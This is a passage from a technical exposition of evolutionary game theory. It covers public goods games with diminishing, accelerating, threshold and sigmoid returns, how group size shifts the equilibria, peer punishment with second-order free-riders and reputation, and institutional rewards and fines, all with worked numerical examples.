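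The gains are d_k = c[(r/N)ωᵏ − 1]. To average them, note that each co-player contributes with probability x, which multiplies the value of the next contribution by ω, and otherwise leaves that value unchanged. The average factor per co-player is 1 − x + ωx. Since the N − 1 co-players are independent,

g(x) = c[(r/N)(1 − x + ωx)^(N−1) − 1],

which is zero at

x* = [1 − (N/r)^(1/(N−1))] / (1 − ω).

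With N = 5, r = 8, ω = 0.7 and c = 1, the gains are 0.60, 0.12, −0.22, −0.45 and −0.62. They change sign once, from positive to negative, and the stable mixture has about 37 per cent contributors.

This mixture requires r to be larger than N. The first gain is (r/N − 1)c, so with r below N and diminishing returns every gain is negative and defectors take over. With r = 8 in a group of five, a lone contributor gets back 1.6 for every unit it contributes, so the game is no longer a strict dilemma, in which contributing always lowers a player's own payoff. The conflict between individual and group is weaker but remains, because defectors in any mixed group still earn c more than the contributors. At the mixture everyone earns 2 on average, whereas each player would earn about 3.4 if all contributed.

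Accelerating returns can support contributors with r below N, but only if they are already common. With r = 3 and ω = 1.2, the first through fifth contributors gain −0.40, −0.28, −0.14, 0.04 and 0.24 by contributing. The gains change sign once, from negative to positive, so the rest point at 68 per cent contributors is unstable. Above it everyone ends up contributing, and below it everyone ends up defecting. If ω is less than about 1.14, even the fifth contributor loses by contributing, and defection takes over from every mixed start.

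Hauert and colleagues also consider a variant in which the benefit has a factor ω for contributors and v for defectors, because the two make different use of the shared good. They could not solve it in general and allowed for as many as N − 1 mixtures. Peña and colleagues show that there are at most two for every group size, since d_(k+1) − d_k is proportional to ω^(k+1) − vᵏ, which changes sign at most once as k grows. In groups of three with b = 3, c = 0.9, ω = 0.75 and v = 0.2, the gains d_0, d_1 and d_2 are 0.10, −0.15 and about 0.21. The population settles at 35 per cent contributors if it starts below 47 per cent, and everyone ends up contributing if it starts above.

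### When one contributor is enough

In the volunteer's dilemma, every member of the group receives b as long as at least one member pays c, and further contributors add nothing. An alarm call has this structure, since the caller takes the risk and everyone else hears the warning. The benefit is not divided among the members, so r plays no part and the result depends on c/b and N. The first gain is b − c and all the others are −c. If c is less than b, there is one change from + to −, and

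g(x) = b(1 − x)^(N−1) − c, so x* = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

With N = 5 and c/b = 0.2, the stable mixture has about 33 per cent contributors. A player gains by volunteering only if none of the four others does. At the stable mixture, the probability of this is 0.2, so the expected benefit of volunteering, 0.2b, equals the cost c.

All five members of a group defect with probability 0.67⁵, or about 13 per cent, and the group then goes without the good. Every player earns 0.8b on average, the same as a volunteer earns with certainty. The average payoff, b[1 − (1 − x)^N] − cx, peaks at about 0.87b with a higher share of contributors, 55 per cent. The population doesn't reach that peak because each player weighs the cost against the benefit to itself, while the average payoff includes the benefit to all N members.

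In some versions the volunteers split the cost, so each of j contributors pays c/j. This is called the snowdrift game, usually illustrated by two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Peña and colleagues note that a single stable mixture exists for any positive costs, however they vary with the number of contributors, provided that a lone volunteer pays less than b. The first gain is then positive and the rest are negative. Splitting the cost raises the share of contributors in the example from 33 to about 46 per cent.

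### Thresholds

At the other extreme, the good may appear only if all N members contribute. The gains are then −c except for the last, which is b − c, and

g(x) = bx^(N−1) − c.

The rest point x* = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)) is unstable. With N = 5 and c/b = 0.2 it lies at about 67 per cent contributors, compared with about 33 per cent in the volunteer's dilemma for the same values. If the population starts above that point, everyone ends up contributing and earning b − c, and if it starts below, everyone ends up defecting and earning nothing. This is a group version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters catch a stag only if both give up the chance of a hare.

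Now let the good require m contributors, with m between 2 and N − 1. A contribution changes the outcome only if exactly m − 1 of the others contribute. That gain is b − c and all others are −c, so for c less than b the pattern is −, +, −, and

g(x) = b · [(N − 1)! / ((m − 1)! (N − m)!)] · x^(m−1) (1 − x)^(N−m) − c.

The first term is b times the probability that a player's contribution decides whether the group succeeds. De Jaegher (2020), in *High thresholds encouraging the evolution of cooperation in threshold public-good games*, calls this the pivot probability. It is highest when a share (m − 1)/(N − 1) of the population contributes. For N = 5 and m = 3 it is 6x²(1 − x)², which peaks at 0.375 when half the population contributes. If c/b is above 0.375, defectors always have the higher payoff and take over from any mixed start. If c/b is 0.2, g is zero when about 24 or 76 per cent of the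 population contributes. The lower point is unstable and the upper one is stable, so a population that starts above 24 per cent moves to about 76 per cent.

The next table gives the results for each threshold, with N = 5 and c/b = 0.2.

| Contributors needed | Unstable point | Stable share of contributors | Chance that a group gets the good there | Contributors can persist if c/b is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
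| 1 | None | 33% | 87% | 1 |
| 2 | 6% | 55% | 87% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 24% | 76% | 91% | 0.375 |
| 4 | 45% | 94% | 97% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

For every threshold above 1, a population of defectors is also stable.

The last column is lowest in the middle, which is De Jaegher's main point. Contributing is worthwhile only if a player can be reasonably sure of being pivotal. When almost everyone in the population contributes, nearly every group of five has four or five contributors, so a player facing a high threshold can be fairly confident that contributing matters. When half the population contributes, groups vary a great deal, and one more contribution is often not enough to reach the threshold or not needed. At c/b = 0.4, a threshold of three therefore leaves only defectors, while a threshold of four allows a stable mixture with 82 per cent contributors. On this argument, larger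 prey that takes more hunters to bring down could make cooperative hunting easier to sustain.

At c/b = 0.4 and m = 4, the population reaches the mixture only if contributors initially make up more than 68 per cent of it. De Jaegher treats all starting compositions as equally likely, so the probability of reaching the mixture is the share of starting compositions that lead to it. If contributors first appear as rare mutants among defectors, their initial share is close to zero, and they cannot spread when the threshold is above one.

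The mixture can also disappear suddenly. *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment* (Archetti and Scheuring, 2011), a review of the biological literature, shows this for groups of three in which two must contribute. The same happens with N = 5 and m = 3, where the stable share of contributors falls from 76 per cent towards a half as c/b rises towards 0.375. Once c/b passes 0.375, both interior rest points vanish and the population evolves to full defection. Lowering the cost again doesn't bring the contributors back, because a population of defectors is stable at any positive cost.

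Refunds remove the minimum share of contributors needed for contributing to spread. In some economic models, contributors pay only if the group reaches its threshold, as when a fundraiser returns the money after missing its target. For N = 5, m = 3 and c/b = 0.2, the gains from contributing become 0, 0, 0.8b, −0.2b and −0.2b as the number of other contributors rises from 0 to 4. The first nonzero gain is now positive, so a few contributors can invade a population of defectors. They spread very slowly at first because they gain only in groups with exactly two other contributors. The share of contributors in the stable mixture rises only from 76 to 77 per cent.

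Repetition can create a threshold in a game with linear returns. Peña and colleagues analyse a model in which reciprocators contribute in the first round and keep contributing as long as at least m members of the group did so in the previous round. Defectors never contribute. Take N = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and m = 3, with T further rounds on average. If fewer than two of the other players are reciprocators, a player who reciprocates loses 0.4 in the first round, and then everyone stops contributing. If exactly two are, reciprocating sustains contributions and earns the player 0.8 in each later round, for a total gain of 0.8T − 0.4. If three or four are, the others continue anyway, and the player loses 0.4 in every round by reciprocating. The gain from reciprocating therefore has the sign pattern −, +, − once T exceeds one half, but the average gain is positive at some frequency of reciprocators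 only if T exceeds about 1.95. With T = 3, the stable mixture has 55 per cent reciprocators, and the population reaches it from any start above 23 per cent. Contributing still lowers a player's payoff in any single round because r is below N.

### Sigmoid returns

Some benefits fall between a smooth curve and a single step. They start slowly, rise steeply and then level off, an S-shape that biologists call sigmoid. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective action in N-person stag hunt dilemmas* (Pacheco, Santos and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of lionesses in Etosha National Park, Namibia, where some drive prey towards others lying in wait. Two lionesses cannot hunt this way, but three can, and four do better. In the paper's model, a group with fewer than m contributors produces nothing, and with m or more each member receives the usual rcj/N, where j is the number of contributors.

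A player's gain from contributing is −c if the group stays below the threshold, (rm/N − 1)c if the contribution brings the group to the threshold, and −κ if the group had already reached it. If r is below N and rm is above N, only the second gain is positive. For N = 5 and m = 3, g peaks at x = m/N, or 60 per cent, and the peak is positive if r exceeds about 3.3. With r = 3, the value used for the linear game, defectors still take over. With r = 4, there is an unstable point at 41 per cent and a stable mixture at 82 per cent. Contributors can therefore persist even though r is below N, which diminishing returns alone do not allow. If r is above N, the last gain is also positive, the upper mixture disappears, and a population that starts with enough contributors ends up with everyone contributing.

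Archetti and Scheuring use a smooth curve that covers most of the cases so far. Each member of a group with j contributors receives

B(j) = b · [a(j) − a(0)] / [a(N) − a(0)], where a(j) = 1/(1 + e^(−h(j − j₀))).

The curve rises most steeply at j₀, and h sets the steepness. The curve approaches a step as h grows and a straight line as h approaches zero. Moving j₀ towards N gives accelerating returns, and moving it towards zero gives diminishing returns.

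They conclude that steepness hardly affects the position of the mixtures unless the curve is nearly straight, so the simple threshold game is a good approximation to most sigmoid ones. A calculation for N = 5, j₀ = 2.5 and c/b = 0.2 agrees. The rest points are at 24 and 76 per cent contributors for the step, 22 and 78 per cent for h = 2, and 21 and 79 per cent for h = 1. But steepness does affect how high the cost can be, since a mixture requires c/b to be below 0.375 for the step, 0.29 for h = 2 and 0.24 for h = 1. Replacing a gentle curve with a step therefore gets the mixture's position about right but overstates how much contributing can cost before the mixture disappears.

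How much these mixtures matter in biology depends on how common nonlinear returns are. Archetti and Scheuring write that they know of no linear public good outside artificial laboratory games. The effect of enzymes, the most frequent example, saturates, so adding more beyond some concentration makes little difference. *Dynamics of growth factor production in monolayers of cancer cells* extends the argument to tumours, where some cells secrete molecules that help their neighbours to grow. Cells often respond to these molecules almost like a switch, which makes a sigmoid benefit likely.

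Borenstein and colleagues concluded that cells that produce a diffusing molecule cannot coexist with cells that don't. *Stable Heterogeneity for the Production of Diffusible Factors in Cell Populations* attributes this result to their assumption of linear benefits and finds that coexistence is likely under a wide range of conditions if the benefit is sigmoid. Cells in that paper's model interact with nearby cells, so the replicator equation for random groups does not apply directly, but the mixtures resemble those in well-mixed populations.

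One common simplification misses these effects because it treats a group as a set of pairs. Each member plays a two-player game with every other member and adds up the payoffs. The gain from contributing is then a sum over co-players, so d_k changes by the same amount each time k increases by one. This means that d_k changes sign at most once and g is a straight line, so a stable and an unstable mixture cannot both occur. Archetti and Scheuring's objection to the simplification is therefore correct for any good with a threshold between 2 and N − 1. *The role of evolutionary game theory in spatial and non-spatial models* repeats the objection in a review of cancer research.

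### How group size shifts the mixture

Larger groups usually have a smaller share of contributors. The table compares three cases. With diminishing returns, r stays at 8 and ω at 0.7, so each member's portion of the pool shrinks as the group grows. In the other two cases, every member receives the full benefit b, and c/b is 0.2. The good requires one volunteer in one of these cases and a majority of the group in the other.

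| Group size | Diminishing returns | One volunteer | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 55% | 89% (from above 11%) |
| 5 | 37% | 33% | 76% (from above 24%) |
| 7 | 7% | 24% | 69% (from above 31%) |
| 9 | 0% | 18% | 64% (from above 36%) |
| 15 | 0% | 11% | 54% (from above 46%) |
| 17 | 0% | 10% | 0% |

In the first column, contributors disappear from N = 8 on because dilution keeps a lone contributor from getting back more than it contributes.

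In the volunteer's dilemma with c/b = 0.2, the stable share of volunteers falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, so the average number of volunteers per group stays close to 1.6. The chance that nobody volunteers, (c/b)^(N/(N−1)), rises with group size, from 4 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of five, and approaches 20 per cent in very large groups.

With a majority threshold, the pivot probability shrinks as the group grows, because the number of contributors in a random group can take more values. Its maximum is 0.375 in groups of five, 0.21 in groups of fifteen and just under 0.2 in groups of seventeen, so at c/b = 0.2 the mixture vanishes in groups of seventeen. Archetti and Scheuring's approximation for large groups implies the same pattern. As N increases, the two rest points approach (m − 1)/(N − 1), and the maximum c/b at which they exist falls.

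Hauert and colleagues write that larger groups generally favour defection, but accelerating returns are an exception. With r = 3 and ω = 1.2, the initial share of contributors needed for contributing to spread rises from 50 per cent in groups of four to 76 per cent in groups of seven, then falls to 53 per cent in groups of twenty. The last contribution in a group of twenty is worth ω¹⁹, or about 32 times as much as the first, which outweighs the effect of splitting each contribution among more people. Few real goods can have returns that keep accelerating for that long, so the general statement holds in practice.

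### Populations with groups of different sizes

Real populations contain groups of several sizes at once. Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, analyse the case of two sizes, each with its own factor ω. They work out in detail a population where a share θ of games has three players and the rest have two. The gain function is the weighted average of the two separate ones:

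g(x) = c(1 − θ)[(r/2)(1 − x + ω₂x) − 1] + cθ[(r/3)(1 − x + ω₃x)² − 1].

Defectors resist rare contributors if r is below 6/(3 − θ), and contributors resist rare defectors if r is above 6/(3ω₂(1 − θ) + 2ω₃²θ). If returns diminish in both kinds of group, or accelerate in both, mixing group sizes only shifts these thresholds, and the population still has at most one equilibrium mixture of contributors and defectors.

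A new outcome becomes possible if returns diminish in one kind of group and accelerate in the other. Llabrés and colleagues map five regions:

- everyone defects;
- everyone contributes;
- the population settles at a stable mixture;
- full defection and full contribution are both stable;
- a stable mixture and full contribution are both stable.

The last region doesn't occur when all groups have the same size and the same ω. In their maps with ω₂ = 0.5, it appears when a tenth of the games have three players and is smaller when a quarter do. They prove that at most two mixtures can be at rest for any two group sizes. Their simulations with 12,000 players agree closely with the formulas.

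For example, when θ = 0.25, ω₂ = 0.5 and ω₃ = 1.8, everyone defects if r is below 2.182. Between 2.182 and 2.186, the only stable outcome is a mixture. Between 2.186 and 2.249, the mixture and full contribution are both stable, and above 2.249 everyone contributes. At r = 2.22, a population that starts with few contributors settles at 18 per cent contributors, and only one that starts with more than 84 per cent reaches full contribution.

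The sign-change rule explains the extra outcome. A two-player game is equivalent to a three-player game in which each player's result depends on one of the other two, picked at random. In this form, the pair game's gains at r = 2.22 and c = 1 are 0.11, −0.17 and −0.45, while the three-player game's are −0.26, 0.33 and 1.40. Their weighted average is 0.018, −0.043 and 0.016, which has the signs +, −, +. This pattern is possible because the average of a falling sequence and a rising one can fall and then rise.

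In this model, a stable mixture of contributors and defectors exists only if r is above 6/(3 − θ), which is at least 2. A contributor paired with a defector then gets back more than it contributes, so the pair games are not strict dilemmas. The mixture depends on these games, just as the mixture under diminishing returns depends on r being larger than N. The formulas also assume that groups are random samples. Llabrés and colleagues find different outcomes on networks where a few players belong to many more groups than the rest.

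### Where the counting rule stops

With three or more sign changes, the rule limits the possible outcomes but does not determine which one occurs. The four-player example of the previous section, with stable mixtures at one quarter and three quarters and an unstable one at a half, has gains in the proportion 9, −13, 13, −9. Changing the two middle gains to −1 and 1 preserves the signs but leaves only the mixture at one half, which becomes stable. The signs +, −, +, − imply only that neither type can take over and that there are one or two stable mixtures, with the number depending on the sizes of the gains. In a sequence 9, −a, a, −9, there are two stable mixtures if a is greater than 9 and one otherwise.

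For longer sequences the modeller usually has to find the zeros of g numerically, which is easy for given parameters but does not give a result that holds for a whole class of games. This limitation seldom matters with two strategies because, according to Peña and colleagues, most public goods games in the literature have at most two sign changes. The gains d_k are also useful outside the replicator equation, since a later test for finite populations under weak selection adds them up.

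The rule applies only to two strategies because it requires the gains to be in order. With two types, a single number k describes the co-players' composition, so the gains can be listed in order of k. With three types, a group of co-players might contain two cooperators and two defectors, or three defectors and a punisher, and such combinations have no natural order. Each payoff difference then depends on two population shares and is zero along a curve in the triangle of population states, rather than at separate points. An equilibrium mixture of all three types occurs where two such curves cross, and the signs of the payoffs don't reveal these crossings.

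The rule still works on each edge of the triangle, because only two types are present there. With the punishment parameters of the previous section, a punisher's payoff minus a defector's is −6.8, −3.8, −0.8, 2.2 and 5.2 as the number of punishers among the other four rises from zero to four. The sign changes once, from − to +, which confirms that the edge has a single unstable point at 57 per cent punishers. Finding whether cooperators could invade there still takes a separate calculation. Archetti and Scheuring mention a case where a third type overturns the two-type result. Defectors always defeat cooperators in the linear game, but adding loners, who stay out for a fixed payoff, can keep all three types in the population.

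## Cooperators, defectors and peer punishers together

The linear game with punishment is simple enough to work out by hand over the whole triangle, first along the edges and then in the interior. The parameters, taken from the invasion table, are N = 5, r = 1.5, c = 4, γ = 1 and β = 2, which give κ = 2.8. Without the benefit B, which every type receives equally, cooperators earn −2.8, defectors −8w and punishers −2.8 − 4y.

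On the edge between cooperators and defectors nobody punishes, and defectors take over as before. Punishers change the outcome on the other two edges.

### Defectors and punishers

Without cooperators, the outcome depends on whether the punishers' share starts above or below the threshold found earlier,

w* = [κ + (N − 1)γ] / [(N − 1)(β + γ)],

which is about 57 per cent here. If (N − 1)β is smaller than κ, there is no such threshold and defectors always win.

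Feng and colleagues derive the same expression and note that a larger fine lowers the threshold. With the numbers used here, the threshold is 34 per cent for β = 4, 15 per cent for β = 10 and 1.7 per cent for β = 100. It approaches zero but never reaches it, because a larger fine does not reduce the 6.8 that a lone punisher loses among defectors. By contrast, Wang, Perc and Szolnoki show in *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* that a finite fine can stop defectors from persisting on networks, where players meet only their neighbours. With four neighbours and the numbers used here, that fine is about 10.3.

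Even if fining cost nothing, the threshold would still be 35 per cent, because punishers also pay to contribute. With fining at its original cost, the threshold falls to 46 per cent for N = 10 and approaches γ/(β + γ), or one third, as N grows.

This calculation does not require the contributions to be useful. If r = 0, contributions return nothing, so the net cost κ is 4 and each member of a population of punishers earns −4. A defector who enters this population saves 4 but pays four fines of 2, so the useless contributions persist. The threshold rises only from 57 to 67 per cent. *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) reached this conclusion. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* later tested it in experiments with groups of four whose contributions were inefficient.

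### Cooperators and punishers

Cooperators and punishers are indistinguishable on the edge without defectors, as *Sustainable institutionalized punishment requires elimination of second-order free-riders* (2012) notes, and every mixture of them is a rest point. Rare defectors grow at rate 2.8 − 8w, so only mixtures with a punisher share above κ / [(N − 1)β], here 35 per cent, repel them. Hauert and colleagues call the point at this limit Q. With β fixed, the limit is lower in larger groups because a defector meets more punishers, and it is 19 per cent for N = 10.

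In *Reward and Punishment in Minigames*, Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001) found the same line of rest points in a two-player version of the game and showed that the Ultimatum Game, a well-known bargaining game, has it too. In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. If only a high and a low offer are possible, making the high offer corresponds to contributing. Refusing the low offer corresponds to punishing, which costs the responder the low offer and the proposer the remainder. When all proposers make the high offer, responders who would refuse a low one earn the same as responders who would accept either.

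### Inside the triangle

When all three types are present, cooperators always earn more than punishers, because they contribute the same amount and pay for no fines. The average payoff cancels when one subtracts the punishers' growth rate from the cooperators', which leaves

d/dt ln(w/x) = −(N − 1)γy.

The ratio of punishers to cooperators therefore falls whenever there are defectors, at a rate proportional to the defectors' share. This means the population cannot rest at a mixture of all three types. It also cannot cycle through such mixtures, because a cycle would return the ratio to an earlier value.

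This formula expresses the second-order free-rider problem, in which cooperators who leave punishment to others spread at the punishers' expense. *Punish, but not too hard* (2010) describes "lazy" cooperators crowding out their "friends", the punishers they depend on to survive.

Two straight lines divide the triangle by which types earn more. Cooperators earn more than defectors if w is above 0.35, and punishers earn more than defectors if w is above 0.35 + 0.5y. The second line runs from Q to the 57 per cent point on the defectors' edge. At that point, cooperators earn 1.73 more than the other two types, so they can invade the mixture. This point repels the population in every direction.

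A curve between the same two points separates populations that end up with only defectors from those in which defectors die out. Dividing the rate of change of y by that of the punishers' share of all contributors gives an equation with an exact solution. For example, when punishers start as 75 per cent of contributors, defectors die out if they start below 27 per cent of the population.

If a population starts with 20 per cent cooperators, 20 per cent defectors and 60 per cent punishers, the defectors die out, but the punishers' share of the contributors falls from 75 to 65 per cent. A population of 15 per cent cooperators, 40 per cent defectors and 45 per cent punishers starts with the same ratio of punishers to cooperators but ends differently. Cooperators have the highest payoff at first, and their share rises to about 21 per cent while the punishers' share falls. Once punishers make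 up less than 35 per cent of the population, defectors earn the most and eventually take over, so the cooperators' early growth leaves them worse off in the long run.

### How small influxes of defectors wear down punishment

Every mixture of cooperators and punishers with more than 35 per cent punishers is a Nash equilibrium, and any small group of defectors that enters it dies out. But punishers pay to fine the defectors, so the population ends up with a smaller share of punishers than before.

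Suppose that 60 per cent of the population are punishers and 40 per cent are cooperators, and that defectors replace 1 per cent of each type. The defectors decline at the rate 8 × 0.6 − 2.8 = 2, so their share is roughly 0.01·e^(−2t), which integrates to 0.005 over time. The logarithm of w/x, the ratio of punishers to cooperators, falls at four times the defectors' share, so it falls by 0.02 in total. The ratio drops from 1.5 to 1.47, leaving 59.5 per cent punishers.

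In general, a small influx of size ε lowers ln(w/x) by

(N − 1)γε / [(N − 1)βw − κ].

The damage increases as punishers become rarer, because defectors then take longer to die out. Writing w₀ for the starting share and w_Q for the limit of 35 per cent, and adding up the steps as if they were infinitely small, the number of influxes needed to reach the limit is

{(N − 1)β · ln[(1 − w_Q)/(1 − w₀)] − κ · ln[w₀(1 − w_Q) / (w_Q(1 − w₀))]} / [(N − 1)γε].

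For w₀ = 0.6 and ε = 0.01 this is about 25. The table gives results for other starting points. Its last column, calculated from the exact solution, gives the largest single influx that does not take over.

| Punishers at the start | Growth rate of rare defectors | Percentage points lost to one 1% influx | 1% influxes needed to reach the limit | Largest single influx that dies out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
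| 90% | −4.4 | 0.08 | 177 | 37% |
| 80% | −3.6 | 0.18 | 95 | 31% |
| 70% | −2.8 | 0.30 | 52 | 23% |
| 60% | −2.0 | 0.48 | 25 | 15% |
| 50% | −1.2 | 0.83 | 9 | 7% |

The approximation is good for influxes of this size. Following the full equations step by step from a punisher share of 60 per cent gives shares of 54 per cent after ten influxes, 46 per cent after twenty and 39 per cent after twenty-four. The twenty-fifth influx takes over. The punishers' share is still above the 35 per cent limit when these defectors arrive, but it falls below the limit before the defectors can die out.

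Smaller influxes do proportionally less damage, so the total matters more than the size of each one. Defectors amounting to about a quarter of the population, arriving a few at a time, are enough to bring down a population with 60 per cent punishers. A higher fine slows the process because it removes defectors sooner and lowers the limit. Doubling β to 4 raises the number of influxes the population survives from 25 to about 153. With the original fine and groups of ten, it survives about 71. *Reward & Punishment* (Hauert, 2005) describes how a population with larger groups may stay cooperative for longer before it collapses.

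The stable part of the edge therefore resists defectors only temporarily. Between influxes of defectors, selection does not act on the mixture, so the punishers' share does not recover. In a finite population, random drift can raise or lower this share, but the influxes always lower it. Once it is below the limit, the next few defectors spread and take over, and neither cooperators nor punishers can then invade. Hauert and colleagues conclude that with occasional random shocks the population always ends up defecting in the long run, just as it would without punishment.

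How quickly this happens depends on how often people defect. In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) consider a population in which everyone intends to contribute and punish but sometimes fails to contribute by mistake. If one contribution in a hundred fails, then with the numbers used here a punisher's payoff is (N − 1)γ × 0.01 = 0.04 lower than a cooperator's, a seventieth of the 2.8 that a defector gains by not contributing. This disadvantage alone would reduce the punishers from 60 to 35 per cent in about 26 units of time.

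Henrich and Boyd argue that such a weak pressure is easy to offset. In their model, people copy successful individuals but also have some tendency to copy whatever is common. The weight on the common behaviour needs to be only about eγ/β to keep punishment in place once nearly everyone punishes, where e is the rate of mistakes. Here that is half a per cent, whereas sustaining contributions without punishment would take more than 50 per cent. The replicator equation doesn't include this tendency to copy common behaviour, which protects punishment only where punishment is already common.

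Other proposals change the payoffs, for example by punishing non-punishers too. Henrich and Boyd point out that the same problem then recurs, because the additional punishment lowers the payoff of whoever carries it out. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) analyses a game in which the multiplication factor depends on the number of punishers in the group, to find conditions that ease the second-order problem in finite populations.

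### A fourth type that defects and punishes

Players decide separately whether to contribute and whether to punish, which gives four types. The fourth is the paradoxical type, which defects but fines other defectors. Hauert also calls it a bully. If u is its share, its payoff, leaving out B, is −8(w + u) − 4(y + u), because it pays both fines and the cost of fining others. In a population made up entirely of this type, each player earns −12, and any of the other three types can invade.

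The paradoxical type does better among cooperators, where there is no one to fine it. The two can coexist when the paradoxical type makes up κ/[(N − 1)(β + γ)] of the population, or 23 per cent. But ordinary defectors invade this mixture at a rate of 0.93, because they benefit from the same contributions without paying to fine anyone.

Four types fill a tetrahedron, which is hard to draw, but the payoffs have a regularity that makes it easier to handle. Punishing costs a player the same amount whether or not the player contributes, and contributing changes a player's payoff by the same amount whether or not the player punishes. The payoffs of punishers and defectors therefore add up to the same total as the payoffs of cooperators and paradoxical players. The replicator equation turns this equality into a conserved quantity:

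K = wy / (xu).

The logarithm of K changes at the rate P_punisher + P_defector − P_cooperator − P_paradoxical, which is zero, so K is constant. Each value of K defines a saddle-shaped surface inside the tetrahedron, and a population that starts on one stays on it. Each surface can therefore be analyzed separately, in two dimensions instead of three.

On the surface K = 1, contributing and punishing are statistically independent, so contributors are no more likely to punish than defectors are. If p is the share of the population that contributes and q the share that punishes, the equations reduce to

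dp/dt = p(1 − p)[(N − 1)βq − κ]

dq/dt = −q(1 − q)(N − 1)γ(1 − p).

Contributing spreads as long as q is above 35 per cent, and punishing declines as long as anyone defects. If contributing spreads fast enough, everyone contributes before q falls below 35 per cent, and the population comes to rest on the edge between cooperators and punishers. Otherwise, contributions start to decline once q falls below 35 per cent, and defectors take over. The other surfaces lead to the same two outcomes, so leaving out the paradoxical type simplifies the picture without changing the conclusion.

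### When players know who punishes

In the game so far, the players know nothing about each other. Hauert and colleagues let a player who normally contributes sometimes learn that no one else in the group punishes, and that player then defects without risk of a fine. In a group without other punishers, this happens with probability μ. Players who normally defect still do so.

The change gives punishers an advantage over cooperators. A punisher's presence keeps the other members contributing, while a cooperator in a group without punishers occasionally loses their contributions. Suppose that there are no defectors and let s be the share of the population that does not punish. A co-player withholds a contribution from a cooperator only if the three other members are also non-punishers, which has probability s³. Each missing contribution costs the cooperator rc/N = 1.2, and there are four co-players,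 so the punishers' advantage is

(N − 1)(rc/N)μs^(N−2) = 4.8μs³.

With μ = 0.2, the value Hauert and colleagues use in their diagrams, this is 0.26 at the 35 per cent point. Punishers now spread along the edge between cooperators and punishers until nearly everyone punishes, so the edge is no longer a line of rest points.

Punishers still pay to fine defectors, so the population can also rest at a mixture of all three types. There, the punishers' advantage from reputation equals the cost of fining, and the fines equal what defectors save by not contributing. For μ = 0.2 this mixture has 59.8 per cent cooperators, 6.6 per cent defectors and 33.6 per cent punishers. It is a saddle, so the population approaches it from two opposite directions and otherwise moves away. The paths leading into it separate populations that end up with only punishers from those that end up with only defectors. With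 four types, each surface contains one such saddle, and all of these saddles approach Q as μ shrinks to zero.

The all-punisher and all-defector populations are now both stable. Hauert and colleagues report that the set of starting points that lead to punishers can be substantial even when μ is very small. In larger groups the saddle lies closer to the cooperators' corner, which enlarges this set.

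Reputation helps punishers little when they are rare among defectors. Without cooperators, the threshold falls only from 57 to 56 per cent, and a lone punisher still loses 6.24 instead of 6.8. But reputation does help punishers recover from small influxes. In a population with 60 per cent punishers and μ = 0.2, ln(w/x) rises at a rate of 0.061, so it recovers the 0.02 lost to a 1 per cent influx in about a third of a unit of time. With μ = 0.01, recovery takes twenty times as long.

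Sigmund and colleagues first obtained this result in their two-player game, where an arbitrarily small probability of knowing the other player's type is enough to change the long-term outcome. This holds if defectors arrive rarely enough for punishers to recover. If defectors are always present, the advantage from reputation must exceed what punishers lose by constantly fining them. When mistakes keep 1 per cent of the population defecting, punishers lose 0.04 per game, and at the 35 per cent limit the advantage exceeds this loss only if μ is above roughly 3 per cent. With μ = 0.2, the population would then settle at about 65 per cent punishers rather than 100, because the advantage shrinks rapidly as cooperators become rare.

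In the two-player game, players who normally defect can also have second thoughts and contribute when they know that they face a punisher. Sigmund and colleagues find that this alone leaves the line of rest points in place, since it has no effect on a population in which everyone already contributes. The outcome changes only if contributors are willing to exploit a player they know to be harmless. If contributors always recognise and exploit non-punishers, and defectors never have second thoughts, the two-player game turns into its mirror image. Defectors and cooperators form a line of rest points, and random shocks eventually lead the population to the punishers' corner, where it stays. Hauert (2007), in a companion page to *Reward & Punishment* on populations with local interactions, points out the irony that people who are readier to take advantage of others can end up in a more cooperative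 population.

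## Rewards, institutions and coordinated punishment

The payoff difference between peer punishers and defectors rises with the punishers' share, so the two types cannot coexist in a stable mixture. That would require a difference that falls through zero as contributors become more common. Whether an incentive scheme produces a stable mixture depends on how the incentive per person changes with the number of contributors. Participation is compulsory in every scheme below, and unless stated otherwise, the examples use N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, so κ = 0.4.

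### A fixed budget for rewards or fines

Suppose an institution collects s (unrelated to the copying constant) from every group member, contributor or not, and so has Ns to spend on each group. Everyone pays the charge, so it cancels out of the payoff difference.

If the institution splits the budget among the contributors, a player who contributes alongside k others receives Ns/(k + 1), and the gains are d_k = −κ + Ns/(k + 1). Averaging them takes one step. The probability that k of the N − 1 co-players contribute, multiplied by N/(k + 1), equals 1/x times the probability that a random group of N has k + 1 contributors. Summing over k covers every group with at least one contributor, and such groups have a total probability of 1 − (1 − x)^N. So

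g(x) = −κ + s[1 − (1 − x)^N]/x.

Hua and Liu (2023), in *Coevolutionary dynamics of population and institutional rewards in public goods games*, reach the same expression and note that the fraction equals 1 + (1 − x) + … + (1 − x)^(N−1). This sum falls from N when contributors are rare to 1 when everyone contributes, so a lone contributor collects the whole budget Ns, but each member of a group of contributors gets only s. If κ lies between s and Ns, g changes from positive to negative once as x increases, and the population settles at a stable mixture.

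If the institution spends the budget on fines instead, a defector in a group with k contributors shares the budget with N − 1 − k other defectors and pays Ns/(N − k). The same argument with the roles exchanged gives

g(x) = −κ + s[1 − x^N]/(1 − x).

The fraction is now 1 + x + … + x^(N−1), which rises from 1 to N as x goes from 0 to 1. When nearly everyone defects, the institution divides its fines among so many defectors that each pays only s, but a lone defector pays Ns. The outcome is therefore bistable for the same range of κ.

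With s = 0.2, the gains from contributing under rewards are 0.6, 0.1, −0.07, −0.15 and −0.2 as the number of other contributors rises from 0 to 4. Under fines, the order of these gains is reversed. Rewards therefore lead to a stable mixture with 48 per cent contributors, while fines create an unstable equilibrium at 52 per cent.

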